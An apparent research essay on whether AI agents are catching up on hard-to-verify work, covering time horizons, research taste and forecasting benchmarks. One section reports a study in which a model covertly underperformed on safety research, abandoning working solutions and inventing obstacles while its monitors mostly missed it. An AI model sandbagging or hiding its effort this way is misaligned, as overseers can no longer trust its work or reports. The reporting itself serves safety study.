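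The calculation uses the same S-shaped curve as METR's. Take 2.8 hours as the typical length in the shorter band and 5.7 hours in the longer one. The two are one doubling apart, so the steepness β is the difference between their log-odds, where the log-odds of a success rate P are ln(P/(1 − P)). For October:

- ln(0.46/0.54) = −0.16 and ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.62, so β = 0.46
- 50% horizon = 2.8 × 2^(−0.16/0.46) ≈ 2.2 hours

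The same steps for March give a β of 0.69 and a horizon of about 51 minutes, so the horizon on delegated work grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months.

METR's benchmark horizon stood at about those levels more than a year earlier. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes by METR's original estimate, almost exactly the level of OpenAI's delegated work 14 months later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had an estimated horizon of 56 minutes, close to the figure of 51 minutes for delegated work in March, 13 months later.

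Other reasonable choices give different lags:

| Method of dating the benchmark | Lag in March 2026 | Lag in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimates, first model past the mark | 13 months | 14 months |
| Revised estimates, interpolating between models | 13 months | 17 months |
| Tracing the 3.6-month trend back from 27 hours | 10 months | 12 months |
| Original estimates, if outsiders need twice as long as OpenAI's researchers | 8 months | 11 months |

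The second row uses METR's revised estimates, which rose from 138 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and from 94 to 121 minutes for its predecessor, o3. By those estimates, the time horizon on the benchmark passed 2.2 hours in about May 2025, three months before GPT-5 came out.

The last row allows for a difference in what "human time" means. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An OpenAI researcher already knows the company's code. If a job that takes the researcher two hours would take a newcomer four, OpenAI's agents are doing harder work than the raw figures suggest, and the lag is shorter. The doubling is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how much longer a newcomer would take on these tasks.

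Errors in METR's human times could instead make the lag longer. When ErnestScribbler included failed human attempts, the benchmark horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Agents would then have reached any given horizon on the benchmark about two months earlier, which would add about two months to the lag in both March and October.

The lag grows in every row, by one to four months over seven months. With inputs this rough, a one-month increase means little, but none of these figures indicates that agents are catching up on delegated work. They are improving at it quickly, at about the pace at which they once improved on METR's benchmark or a little slower. If researchers did shift toward easier tasks, agents' true progress was slower and the lag grew by more.

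### The gap at 80% success

A 50% success rate is low for most jobs, and the comparison looks worse at the 80% rate Naam uses. For the benchmark side, he converts the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many tests, into a METR-style time horizon. For the same models, the converted horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. He found ratios of 111 and 114 for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI progress accelerates dramatically.

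Naam also estimated that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast.

The Google data come from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for one of Google's newest models. The report's conclusions are consistent with a short horizon. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but some components were becoming automated while people remained involved.

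The curve for OpenAI's delegated tasks gives similar results. Its 80% point is about 16 minutes in October, close to Naam's 12, and about 13 minutes in March, so an agent that can now do many half-day tasks still fails at a fair number of 15-minute ones. The 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon barely moved, because success improved proportionally more on longer tasks.

The ratio at 80% is uncertain, however, because these horizons fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Fithian found that difficulty barely changes with task length. If the same is true of delegated tasks, a change of a few percentage points in the success rate could move the 80% horizon from 12 minutes to 5 or 25. The ratio of 33 could therefore easily have been 15 or 80.

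Naam answers three objections to his case that deserve different weights. One is that ECI may not be the ideal measure, and this is a serious problem for his largest ratios. METR's measured 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of only about five and a half hours, if the usual ratio of one fifth still holds. Naam's converted figure for the best models is about five times that. The objection matters much less for his comparison of the same models, because 33 times 12 minutes is 6.6 hours, close to what METR's measurements imply.

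Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has published less detail than OpenAI. If Anthropic's models set the benchmark record while OpenAI's do the delegated work, some of the gap is a difference between companies. Comparing the same models avoids this problem, and a large gap remains. Anthropic's own figures can't settle the question because they measure neither unassisted success nor a time horizon. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. But Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it does the larger part of a task from a general instruction, with a person overseeing it, and some of the ratings came from Claude.

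The third objection, which may be the strongest, is that some real-world tasks are impossible. Benchmark designers try to remove tasks that nobody could complete, but researchers at a company sometimes ask for things that can't be done, for example because the agent lacks a permission or the idea doesn't work. If a fifth of requests are impossible, even a perfect agent can't succeed on more than 80%.

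The effect is easy to estimate with the October figures by dividing the success rates by the share of tasks that are possible and fitting the curve again:

| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |

Impossible tasks could therefore make the measured horizons understate agents' ability considerably, especially at the 80% success level. But METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours is still more than six times the 50% horizon in the last row, and its implied 80% horizon is more than seven times the 80% horizon in that row.

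Greenblatt had earlier estimated the gap at only two- to threefold. The October data come close to that only under two generous assumptions together. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible and newcomers would need twice as long as OpenAI's researchers, the 50% horizon would be a little over eight hours in METR's terms, and the gap would be slightly more than threefold. Without either assumption, the gap is about twelvefold. Naam is probably right that the gap is large and growing as a ratio, though his headline figures exaggerate its size. His conclusion that forecasts of rapid progress are wrong needs more support, because a horizon that doubles every five months also gets long fairly soon.

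### Work that people grade

Holistic grading measures quality more directly than a classifier's estimate of success does. Three benchmarks grade holistically against human standards, and their estimates of the lag differ.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a care plan. The tasks took an expert about seven hours on average. Other professionals in the same field compared the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

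Taken at face value, these results leave hardly any lag. By late 2025 models were matching or beating experts on seven-hour tasks more often than not, when the longest time horizon in METR's revised estimates was 5.3 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. But the comparison overstates the models' ability, because winning or tying against one expert's work is a different standard from completing a task correctly. A legal brief may be judged better than the expert's and still contain an error that a client couldn't accept. At 83%, the benchmark also has little room left to show further progress.

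GDPval leaves out much of what makes work messy. The model receives a complete request with the files it needs and produces its answer in one go. It doesn't have to work out what a manager wants, ask a colleague for a missing number, or revise a draft after criticism. When OpenAI shortened the prompts to remove context, GPT-5 did worse.

GDPval's tasks are hard to grade but self-contained, and models have almost no lag on them. OpenAI's delegated research tasks mostly have an outcome that someone can establish, yet the lag is around a year. Missing context may therefore hold agents back more than unclear standards do. If so, companies could shorten the lag considerably by giving agents better access to documents, past decisions and the people who know the answers, even if the models' judgment didn't improve.

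*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) provides a harder test of finished work. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Many failures were basic, such as corrupt files and missing parts. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

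The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is the best evidence that agents are catching up on real work. It is an increase of 3.3 in log-odds over 13 months. At its current pace, METR's horizon would have doubled 3.6 times in that period. The freelance horizon grew faster than that if each doubling of project length lowers the log-odds of success by less than 0.92. The drop per doubling was 0.46 and 0.69 for OpenAI's delegated tasks, and about 0.6 for METR's benchmark. If it is also 0.6 for freelance projects, the freelance horizon would have doubled about every 2.4 months, and the lag would have shrunk substantially.

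This result calls for caution because it depends on one very recent model. In Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both score only about 21%. Using that score over the same period lowers the threshold from 0.92 to about 0.65, and most of the catching up disappears. The freelance projects also involve many images, drawings and 3D files, and METR had found visual computer use to be far behind software. An agent that learns to open its own drawing and notice a missing wall could gain many points at once. That would be useful, but some of the progress would be in perception and tool use rather than in deciding what a client needs.

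The index also excludes projects that require working with a team or going back and forth with the client. Each brief was clear enough for an outside freelancer to complete. Evaluators judge the files without using them in a business, so a logo that looks as good as the original may still be less useful to the company that ordered it.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades AI-written code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them, as METR did in its study of 18 issues. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest result in Anthropic's comparison. Compared with METR's zero out of 15, this suggests that the softer requirements of software work have become much less of an obstacle since early 2025. However, the two results come from different tasks and graders, so the difference between them doesn't measure the rate of progress. The benchmark also launched only in October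 2026, so there are few earlier scores to compare.

A decision to merge also comes early in the life of the code. It shows that the change met the project's standards at the time. Someone still had to decide that the change was worth making, and problems may appear only months later, when another developer tries to build on it.

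## Can AI choose, design and judge research as experts do?

Before an agent runs an experiment, someone has to decide that it is worth running. An AI without research taste could still do much of a laboratory's work, but people would have to keep telling it what to do next.

Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, thinks some of the most important research decisions can't be turned into a target to optimize. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) interviewed him and two other researchers about AI that builds better AI. According to the journalist 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill's example was the origin of GPT. DeepMind was trying to solve intelligence through games when Alec Radford of OpenAI chose to train a network to predict the next piece of text. O'Neill attributed that choice to intuition, because Radford could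 not have reached it by improving a score step by step.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that each new model astonishes people but starts to seem dim after they have used it for a while. He blamed the models' limited judgment in research and engineering. Many people who work with models daily have a similar impression, but few tests measure this judgment directly.

### Designing an evaluation that someone would use

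The November update by Kinniment and colleagues also included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Yet METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

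The two verdicts are compatible if the bar marks competent work and "useful" means that METR would want to run the evaluation. Suppose a model proposes to test whether AI can recognise a failed training run. It suggests collecting 200 old runs, hiding the outcomes and asking whether each one failed. The proposal is competent, but if most of the failed runs stopped early, a model could score well just by looking at the length of the log. An experienced designer would notice this before anyone collected the runs. Even a corrected version might not be useful if METR already had a similar test.

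If the bar were METR's standard for adopting an evaluation, a model just above it should have produced a useful design at least occasionally, and the two verdicts would conflict. So the bar is probably below the level of a useful design, though this is an inference.

The absence of useful designs is stronger evidence if there were many designs. Zero useful designs out of 10 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 26%, and zero out of 50 with a rate of up to about 6%. A good researcher from another organisation might also fail to produce anything METR wanted in the first week, because they wouldn't know which risks worry METR's staff, which tests the staff have already tried or what they have the resources to run. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from missing context, as it seems to with OpenAI's delegated tasks, and a model with access to METR's internal documents might do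 better without any improvement in taste.

The number of useful designs stayed at zero, but the grade rose. The change in grade is better evidence on whether AI is catching up, because a pass mark can hide steady progress. But two grades a year apart don't give a rate of progress. At the current doubling time, the time horizon on verifiable tasks grows about tenfold in a year, and nobody knows how many doublings separate "clearly below" from "borderline above".

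Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

METR saw signs of the same weakness when it tested individual models before release. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. On a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

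Five months later, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this judgment mainly on information from Anthropic and on the model's strong performance in a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR still thought, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

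There is also much more evidence about checkable work than about work that is hard to check. METR's (2026) September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 included Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, but it relied primarily on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Although one open-ended task can reveal a weakness, it can't show how fast that weakness is disappearing.

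### Judging other people's arguments

In METR's other judgment task, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. The task was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a Redwood Research dataset that METR (2026) had used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5. LMCA covers conceptual reasoning, which *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) describes as the philosophy-like reasoning people need when they can't run an experiment or write a proof. Much of AI safety strategy involves this kind of reasoning.

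*Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)* describes a dataset for judging arguments rather than conclusions, because experts in these fields often disagree about the right conclusion. The premise is that an argument is easier to evaluate in context than the conclusion it supports. Each item pairs a position, which can be anything from one line to a long essay, with a critique that tries to refute it as fully as possible. Experts rate the critique on seven criteria, including strength, correctness, clarity and centrality.

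An invented example shows why one criterion wouldn't be enough. Someone argues that AI companies will slow down voluntarily once they see clear danger. One critic replies that the first company to slow down would lose customers to its rivals. Another replies that the argument never defines "clear danger". Both may be correct, but the first objection threatens the whole argument, while a better definition would answer the second. A model that only looked for mistakes could rate the two critiques equally.

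Epoch AI reports that the full dataset has 560 positions, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The raters discussed large disagreements and revised their ratings. Four to six people independently rated each of about 50 arguments, and the dataset's creators estimate from the agreement among these raters that the highest achievable score is around 85.

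That ceiling may be higher than a typical expert would score. Suppose each label equals an argument's true quality plus some random error, and that a perfect judge would score 85 because of the error in the labels. The share of variation in the labels that reflects true quality is then 0.85², or 0.72. An expert whose ratings contain as much error as the labels would have a correlation of only 0.72 with them:

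- correlation of a perfect judge with the labels = √0.72 = 0.85
- correlation of an equally error-prone expert with the labels = 0.72

On these assumptions, a model scoring 78 would be a better judge than a typical expert but would still fall short of the best possible score. So a claim that models are below human level on such a test depends on whether "human level" means a typical expert's score or the best possible one.

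For comparison with tests that ask which of two proposals is better, a correlation ρ can be converted into a rate of agreement. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, they put a random pair in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

This gives 76% for a correlation of 0.72 and 82% for 0.85. Baig and colleagues estimated 77% for a human researcher on TASTE, their test of AI safety proposals. The similarity is partly luck, because TASTE kept only pairs that its raters felt confident about. Still, competent people can often disagree on both tests, so a model can match experts by agreeing with them not much more than three quarters of the time.

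Correlation also doesn't detect some mistakes that would matter in practice. A model that rated three arguments 5, 6 and 7 would correlate perfectly with experts who rated them 2, 5 and 8, because both sets of ratings are evenly spaced. The model would rank the arguments correctly but give bad advice to someone deciding whether the weakest deserved a month of work.

Prompted models' scores may understate their abilities. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* provides evidence that simple fine-tuning, which is brief extra training on examples, can draw out models' ability to evaluate conceptual reasoning. If a little training produces a large gain, most of the skill was probably already there, and the gap could close faster than the trend in prompted scores suggests. But the trained judge might instead have learned the habits of one group of raters, so a better test would check whether it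 also agrees with experts who did not contribute to the training data.

People disagree about whether faster progress in conceptual reasoning would be good for safety. williawa argues that current AIs are safe in large part because they are weak at it, which stops models that are already somewhat misaligned from forming coherent plans against their developers. williawa is responding to researchers who want to improve this skill deliberately and expect it to help safety research more than scheming. On either view, a rising LMCA score would matter for buffer time, because it could bring some dangers closer and also make AI more useful in the time that remains, but the score alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

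### When reviewers like an idea that doesn't work

Expert ratings of research ideas have a weakness, because an idea is a prediction about work that nobody has done yet. LMCA avoids this problem by using arguments, which are complete when the reader sees them.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Some wrote research ideas on set topics, and a language model generated ideas on the same topics. The team rewrote the ideas in a uniform style to hide their source, and reviewers rated them without knowing which were the AI's. They judged the AI's ideas more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible. Many people took this as a sign that AI could already match researchers at coming up with ideas.

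In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers tested what happens when people carry the ideas out. They randomly assigned AI and human ideas to 43 experts, who each spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a four-page paper. Other experts reviewed the papers blind. Scores fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's earlier advantage disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

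The reversal is weak evidence because it rests on only 43 projects. The larger drop for the AI's ideas matters more, because it means that reviewers overrated them relative to the human ones when they had read only the proposals. Reviewers could be lenient towards novelty, as they are towards polished prose. An unusual combination of methods looks original on paper, and its faults may appear only when someone tries to choose a dataset or a fair baseline.

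These ideas came from a 2024 model, so the results are weak evidence of how good today's ideas are. But proposal ratings could still mislead with newer models. If those models learn to write proposals that reviewers like, ratings could rise for years without the experiments turning out any better. The same problem applies to METR's evaluation designs until someone builds and runs them.

Finished papers are better evidence than proposals. For *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), Yamada and colleagues at the company Sakana AI submitted three AI-generated papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated but not which. One paper scored above the average threshold for acceptance, and the team withdrew it afterward as planned. However, people had picked the three papers from a larger batch, and that choice is one of the main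 things a test of research taste should measure. Workshops also accept a larger share of papers than main conferences do, and Sakana thought that none of the three would have met the main conference's standard.

### Predicting which experiment will win

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could judge research ideas. Given descriptions of two ideas with the same goal, the model had to predict which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Its predictions were checked against the benchmark results, not reviewers' opinions. The test used 1,585 pairs published after the underlying model's training data ended, so the model couldn't remember the results.

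Ordinary models, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance. The team then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. This system was right 77% of the time on the full test. On a set of natural-language-processing ideas that human experts also judged, the system scored 64.4% and the experts 48.9%. The system scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas, some of them AI-generated.

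The experts did no better than a coin flip, perhaps because short descriptions leave out the details on which a result depends, or because researchers are much worse at this kind of prediction than they believe. In either case, beating them on this task is weak evidence of research taste. Researchers who choose their own projects can run a small pilot, ask a colleague or change the idea after a bad result, but this task allowed only a single guess.

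The jump from chance to 77% is more important for buffer time. It came from training on the outcomes of old experiments, which turned one part of research taste into a task with known answers. Thousands of published comparisons can provide such answers, but they don't show whether a benchmark was worth caring about, so this method can teach a model to choose between two solutions much sooner than it can teach it to choose a problem.

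A model can also make up for poor taste by considering more ideas. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, and an expert whose ratings have a correlation of 0.85 with true quality picks the best of 10. On average, the chosen idea will be 1.3 standard deviations better than a typical one. A model with a correlation of 0.5 that picks the best of 100 will average 1.25. Each figure is the correlation multiplied by the expected maximum of the sample, which is about 1.54 standard deviations for 10 ideas and 2.51 for 100.

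A model can generate 100 ideas cheaply. But the calculation assumes that the model's ideas are as good on average as the expert's and that its errors in judging them are random. If it overrates a certain kind of idea, such as clever combinations that fail in practice, a larger batch gives it more chances to pick a bad one. The 2025 execution study suggests that this risk is real. Large batches help most where ideas are easiest to check, because a cheap pilot experiment can catch the model's mistakes.

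### What OpenAI's researchers say

OpenAI interviewed its researchers for the November report that included the success rates on delegated tasks. According to The Rundown AI, they criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", output that looks plausible but has little value. When asked about a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they said people had come up with them. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining.

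This may be the most direct evidence that AI is starting to contribute ideas to frontier research. But "helped generate" could mean that an agent proposed a change nobody had considered, or that a researcher asked it to test forty variants of a known method, noticed one odd result and realised what it implied. Only the first would require much taste from the agent. Interviews afterwards are a poor way to tell which happened, since people don't remember precisely where an idea came from.

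Pretraining ideas are also relatively easy to check. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and a small training run gives an early indication of whether a change helps. A good pretraining idea is therefore weaker evidence of an agent's judgment in areas without such a measure. This limitation gives little reassurance about the danger of automated AI research, because better pretraining would help AI systems build stronger successors.

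In September OpenAI wrote that people still chose what to research, which findings to follow up, and whether to scale up, pause or release a system. It classifies agents' work using Epoch AI's division of AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It measures each category by how much text agents produce, so the small share for high-level planning may understate the agents' influence. An agent can recommend abandoning a project in one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines.

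OpenAI could get a better measure by recording, for each project that went ahead, who first proposed it, who argued for dropping the alternatives, and whether the person in charge changed the agent's plan. If researchers overruled agents less often each quarter and the results were just as good, that would be strong evidence that the agents' taste was improving. The decline would be a cause for concern, however, if it happened because researchers had stopped checking the plans.

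One interviewee had "no confidence" that researchers' advantage in ideas would last. The interviewee works with models unavailable to the public, so this forecast deserves some weight, but it is one person's view. In a separate survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Researchers evidently find agents very valuable despite the agents' poor judgment, so high demand for agents isn't a sign that they have good research taste.

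### When a model doesn't try its best

All these tests depend on the model doing its best, but OpenAI found a case where one didn't. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that the company's staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research without admitting that it was holding back.

OpenAI measured the effect with matched coding tasks framed either as safety research or as capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. Because the tasks were matched, a lack of skill can't easily explain the difference. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

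The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. But the model concealed its choice, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

The effect on a measured lag could be noticeable. Going from 10% to 16% raises the log-odds of success by 0.54. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by about 0.6, as it does on METR's benchmark, that increase equals roughly nine tenths of a doubling, or a little over three months of progress at the current pace. This is only a rough estimate, because the share of items completed isn't quite the same as a success rate. If newer models hold back more than older ones, progress will also look slower than it is.

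Evaluation design and arguments about AI safety are close enough to safety research that the same thing could happen there. There is no evidence that it did in METR's tests, and the model tested, Claude Opus 5.5, comes from a different company and may behave differently. Holding back on this scale also couldn't explain the absence of useful designs by itself. If 5% of a model's designs would have been useful, the chance of seeing none in 30 would be 21%. Cutting that rate in the same proportion, to about 3%, would raise the chance to 39%. A model that regularly produced good designs would still have produced some at this rate of holding back.

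Researchers can check for this problem by giving a model the same judgment task under several framings. For example, a proposal to detect faults in a database and a proposal to detect deception in an AI may need almost identical experiments. If a model designs the database experiment well and the deception experiment badly, its taste is better than its safety score implies. That would worry people who hope to use AI for safety research during the buffer time, because they couldn't rely on the model to use the skill it has.

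### What would count as expert-level research taste?

No existing test covers the whole skill. LMCA tests the judgment of arguments, METR's design task tests the construction of an experiment, and the 2025 prediction study tests the choice between ideas that someone else has supplied. A convincing demonstration would connect choices to results, roughly as follows:

1. Researchers collect several hundred proposals from people and models, and rewrite them in the same style.
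2. Models and experienced researchers get the same background documents and the same budget, and each choose which proposals to fund.
3. Separate teams carry out the chosen projects without knowing who chose them. They also carry out a random sample of the rejected ones, so that the trial can detect good ideas that a judge missed.
4. Experts rate the results blind, once when the projects finish and again a year later.

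A model would have expert-level taste if the projects it chose turned out at least as well as those chosen by a typical experienced researcher in the same field, including when it had to propose the projects itself. It should also choose well in fields where its developer hadn't trained it on past outcomes. Matching experts' opinions of proposals wouldn't be enough, because those opinions predicted results poorly in the execution study.

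The trial would need to be large. With 92 pairs, the size of TASTE, a score of 77% has a margin of error of about 9 points, which is too wide to separate a good judge from a mediocre one. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take around 750 pairs. At 100 hours per project, even 300 projects would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of one person's work. Agents can now do much of the coding, so the trial would cost far less than in 2025, but the same agents would have to work on every project and not favour ideas from their own model.

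Partial success would still be informative. A model might choose well among proposals for improving a training run, where a measurement soon shows whether the choice was good, but poorly among proposals for an unfamiliar research field. That model would have most of the taste it needs to speed up current methods of building AI, but not the kind of taste O'Neill saw in the decision to predict text.

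## Can AI make forecasts and strategies that hold up?

Nobody can check a forecast until the outcome is known. Forecasting is therefore harder to verify than code, which a program can test in seconds, but easier to verify than research taste, which experts may still dispute years later. Forecasters have to weigh incomplete evidence, as strategists do, but polished prose can't raise their score.

### Scoring a forecast

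Most comparisons use the Brier score, the average squared distance between a forecast and what happened:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that a central bank will cut rates, 30% that a strike will end by Friday, and 60% that a bill will pass. The bank cuts rates, but the strike continues and the bill fails. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and their average, the Brier score, is 0.16. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

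The score also rewards honesty, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains. A forecaster who thinks an event is 80% likely expects to score 0.16 by saying so and a worse 0.20 by rounding up to 100%. But a low score can also come from easy questions. If only 5% of the events on a list happen, answering 5% every time scores about 0.05 with no knowledge of any particular question. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares models' scores with what base rates alone would achieve, using 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events.

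### AI against expert forecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, and half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Lower scores are better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, scored 0.117, and Grok 4.20, which the institute ran a year later, scored 0.102. Superforecasters were still 0.017 points ahead, but the trend suggested that AI would match them in November 2026.

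Parity came about four months sooner. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters on market questions.

The human forecasts in this comparison are old. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 39 superforecasters made them on a single day in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. Today's models answer different questions, so the benchmark has to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although their usual method includes teamwork and updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest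 in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges that its own extrapolation grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

Tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus avoid this problem, because ten professional forecasters, or Pros, answer the same questions as the AI bots in the same season. In spring 2026, 173 bots entered. Metaculus chose the best ten by their results on other questions, combined their forecasts, and compared this team with the Pros on 99 questions, while hiding the Pros' forecasts from the bots. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better:

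| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The last interval follows from the p-value of 0.935 in the newest results, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The scores are logarithmic, so on yes-or-no questions a score of −20 means that the Pros on average gave the actual outcome a probability about 1.2 times as high as the bots did.

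The bots made no clear progress against the Pros until mid-2025, then closed almost the whole gap in under a year. Individual Pros still have an edge. In the summer, four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

Much of the bots' skill comes from the software around the model, which searches for news and combines several forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses and outside work, estimates that good software improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems.

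Matching experts is strong evidence of progress but weaker evidence of catching up with verifiable skills, because chance limits how far apart good forecasters can be. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches, and their Brier scores ranged only from 0.506 to 0.546. (The score sums the errors for a win, a draw and a loss, so giving each a one-third chance would score 0.67.) In a comparison with bookmakers' final odds, the best model scored 0.497 and the bookmakers 0.498. If experts are close to the limit, a model that improves at any steady rate will eventually match them.

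Bots may also have succeeded without matching experts' judgment. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thinks they are now close, though he works with an AI forecasting company. He still considers AI's judgment generally worse than people's, but he now thinks judgment matters less in forecasting than he used to. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For example, the company's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. If thorough research explains most of the improvement, matching people at forecasting is only modest evidence of AI's ability on tasks where more research doesn't help.

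### Leaked answers and borrowed prices

Waiting for events is slow, so some researchers test models on questions that have already resolved. The answer can then leak, because the model's training data may cover the event or its search tool may return an article updated afterward. Instructing the model to ignore this information doesn't work well. One experiment in *AI forecasting in 2026* found a 52% gap in Brier scores between models told to ignore the outcome and models that had no information about it.

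Even a few leaks can make a system appear to beat human forecasters. AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, slightly better than the superforecaster median of 0.111. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. If a leak lets a system answer perfectly, leaks on 3% of the questions would be enough to produce that difference. The share of affected questions could be well above 1.65% because a forecast can draw on many search results, although not every leak gives the answer away.

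ForecastBench prevents answers from leaking by asking about future events, but it shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the deadline, and a model can score well by repeating that price. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus calculated how much the price helps on the leaderboard's 100-point version of the Brier score, where higher is better and, as Epoch AI explains, 50 corresponds to an uninformed guess:

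| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
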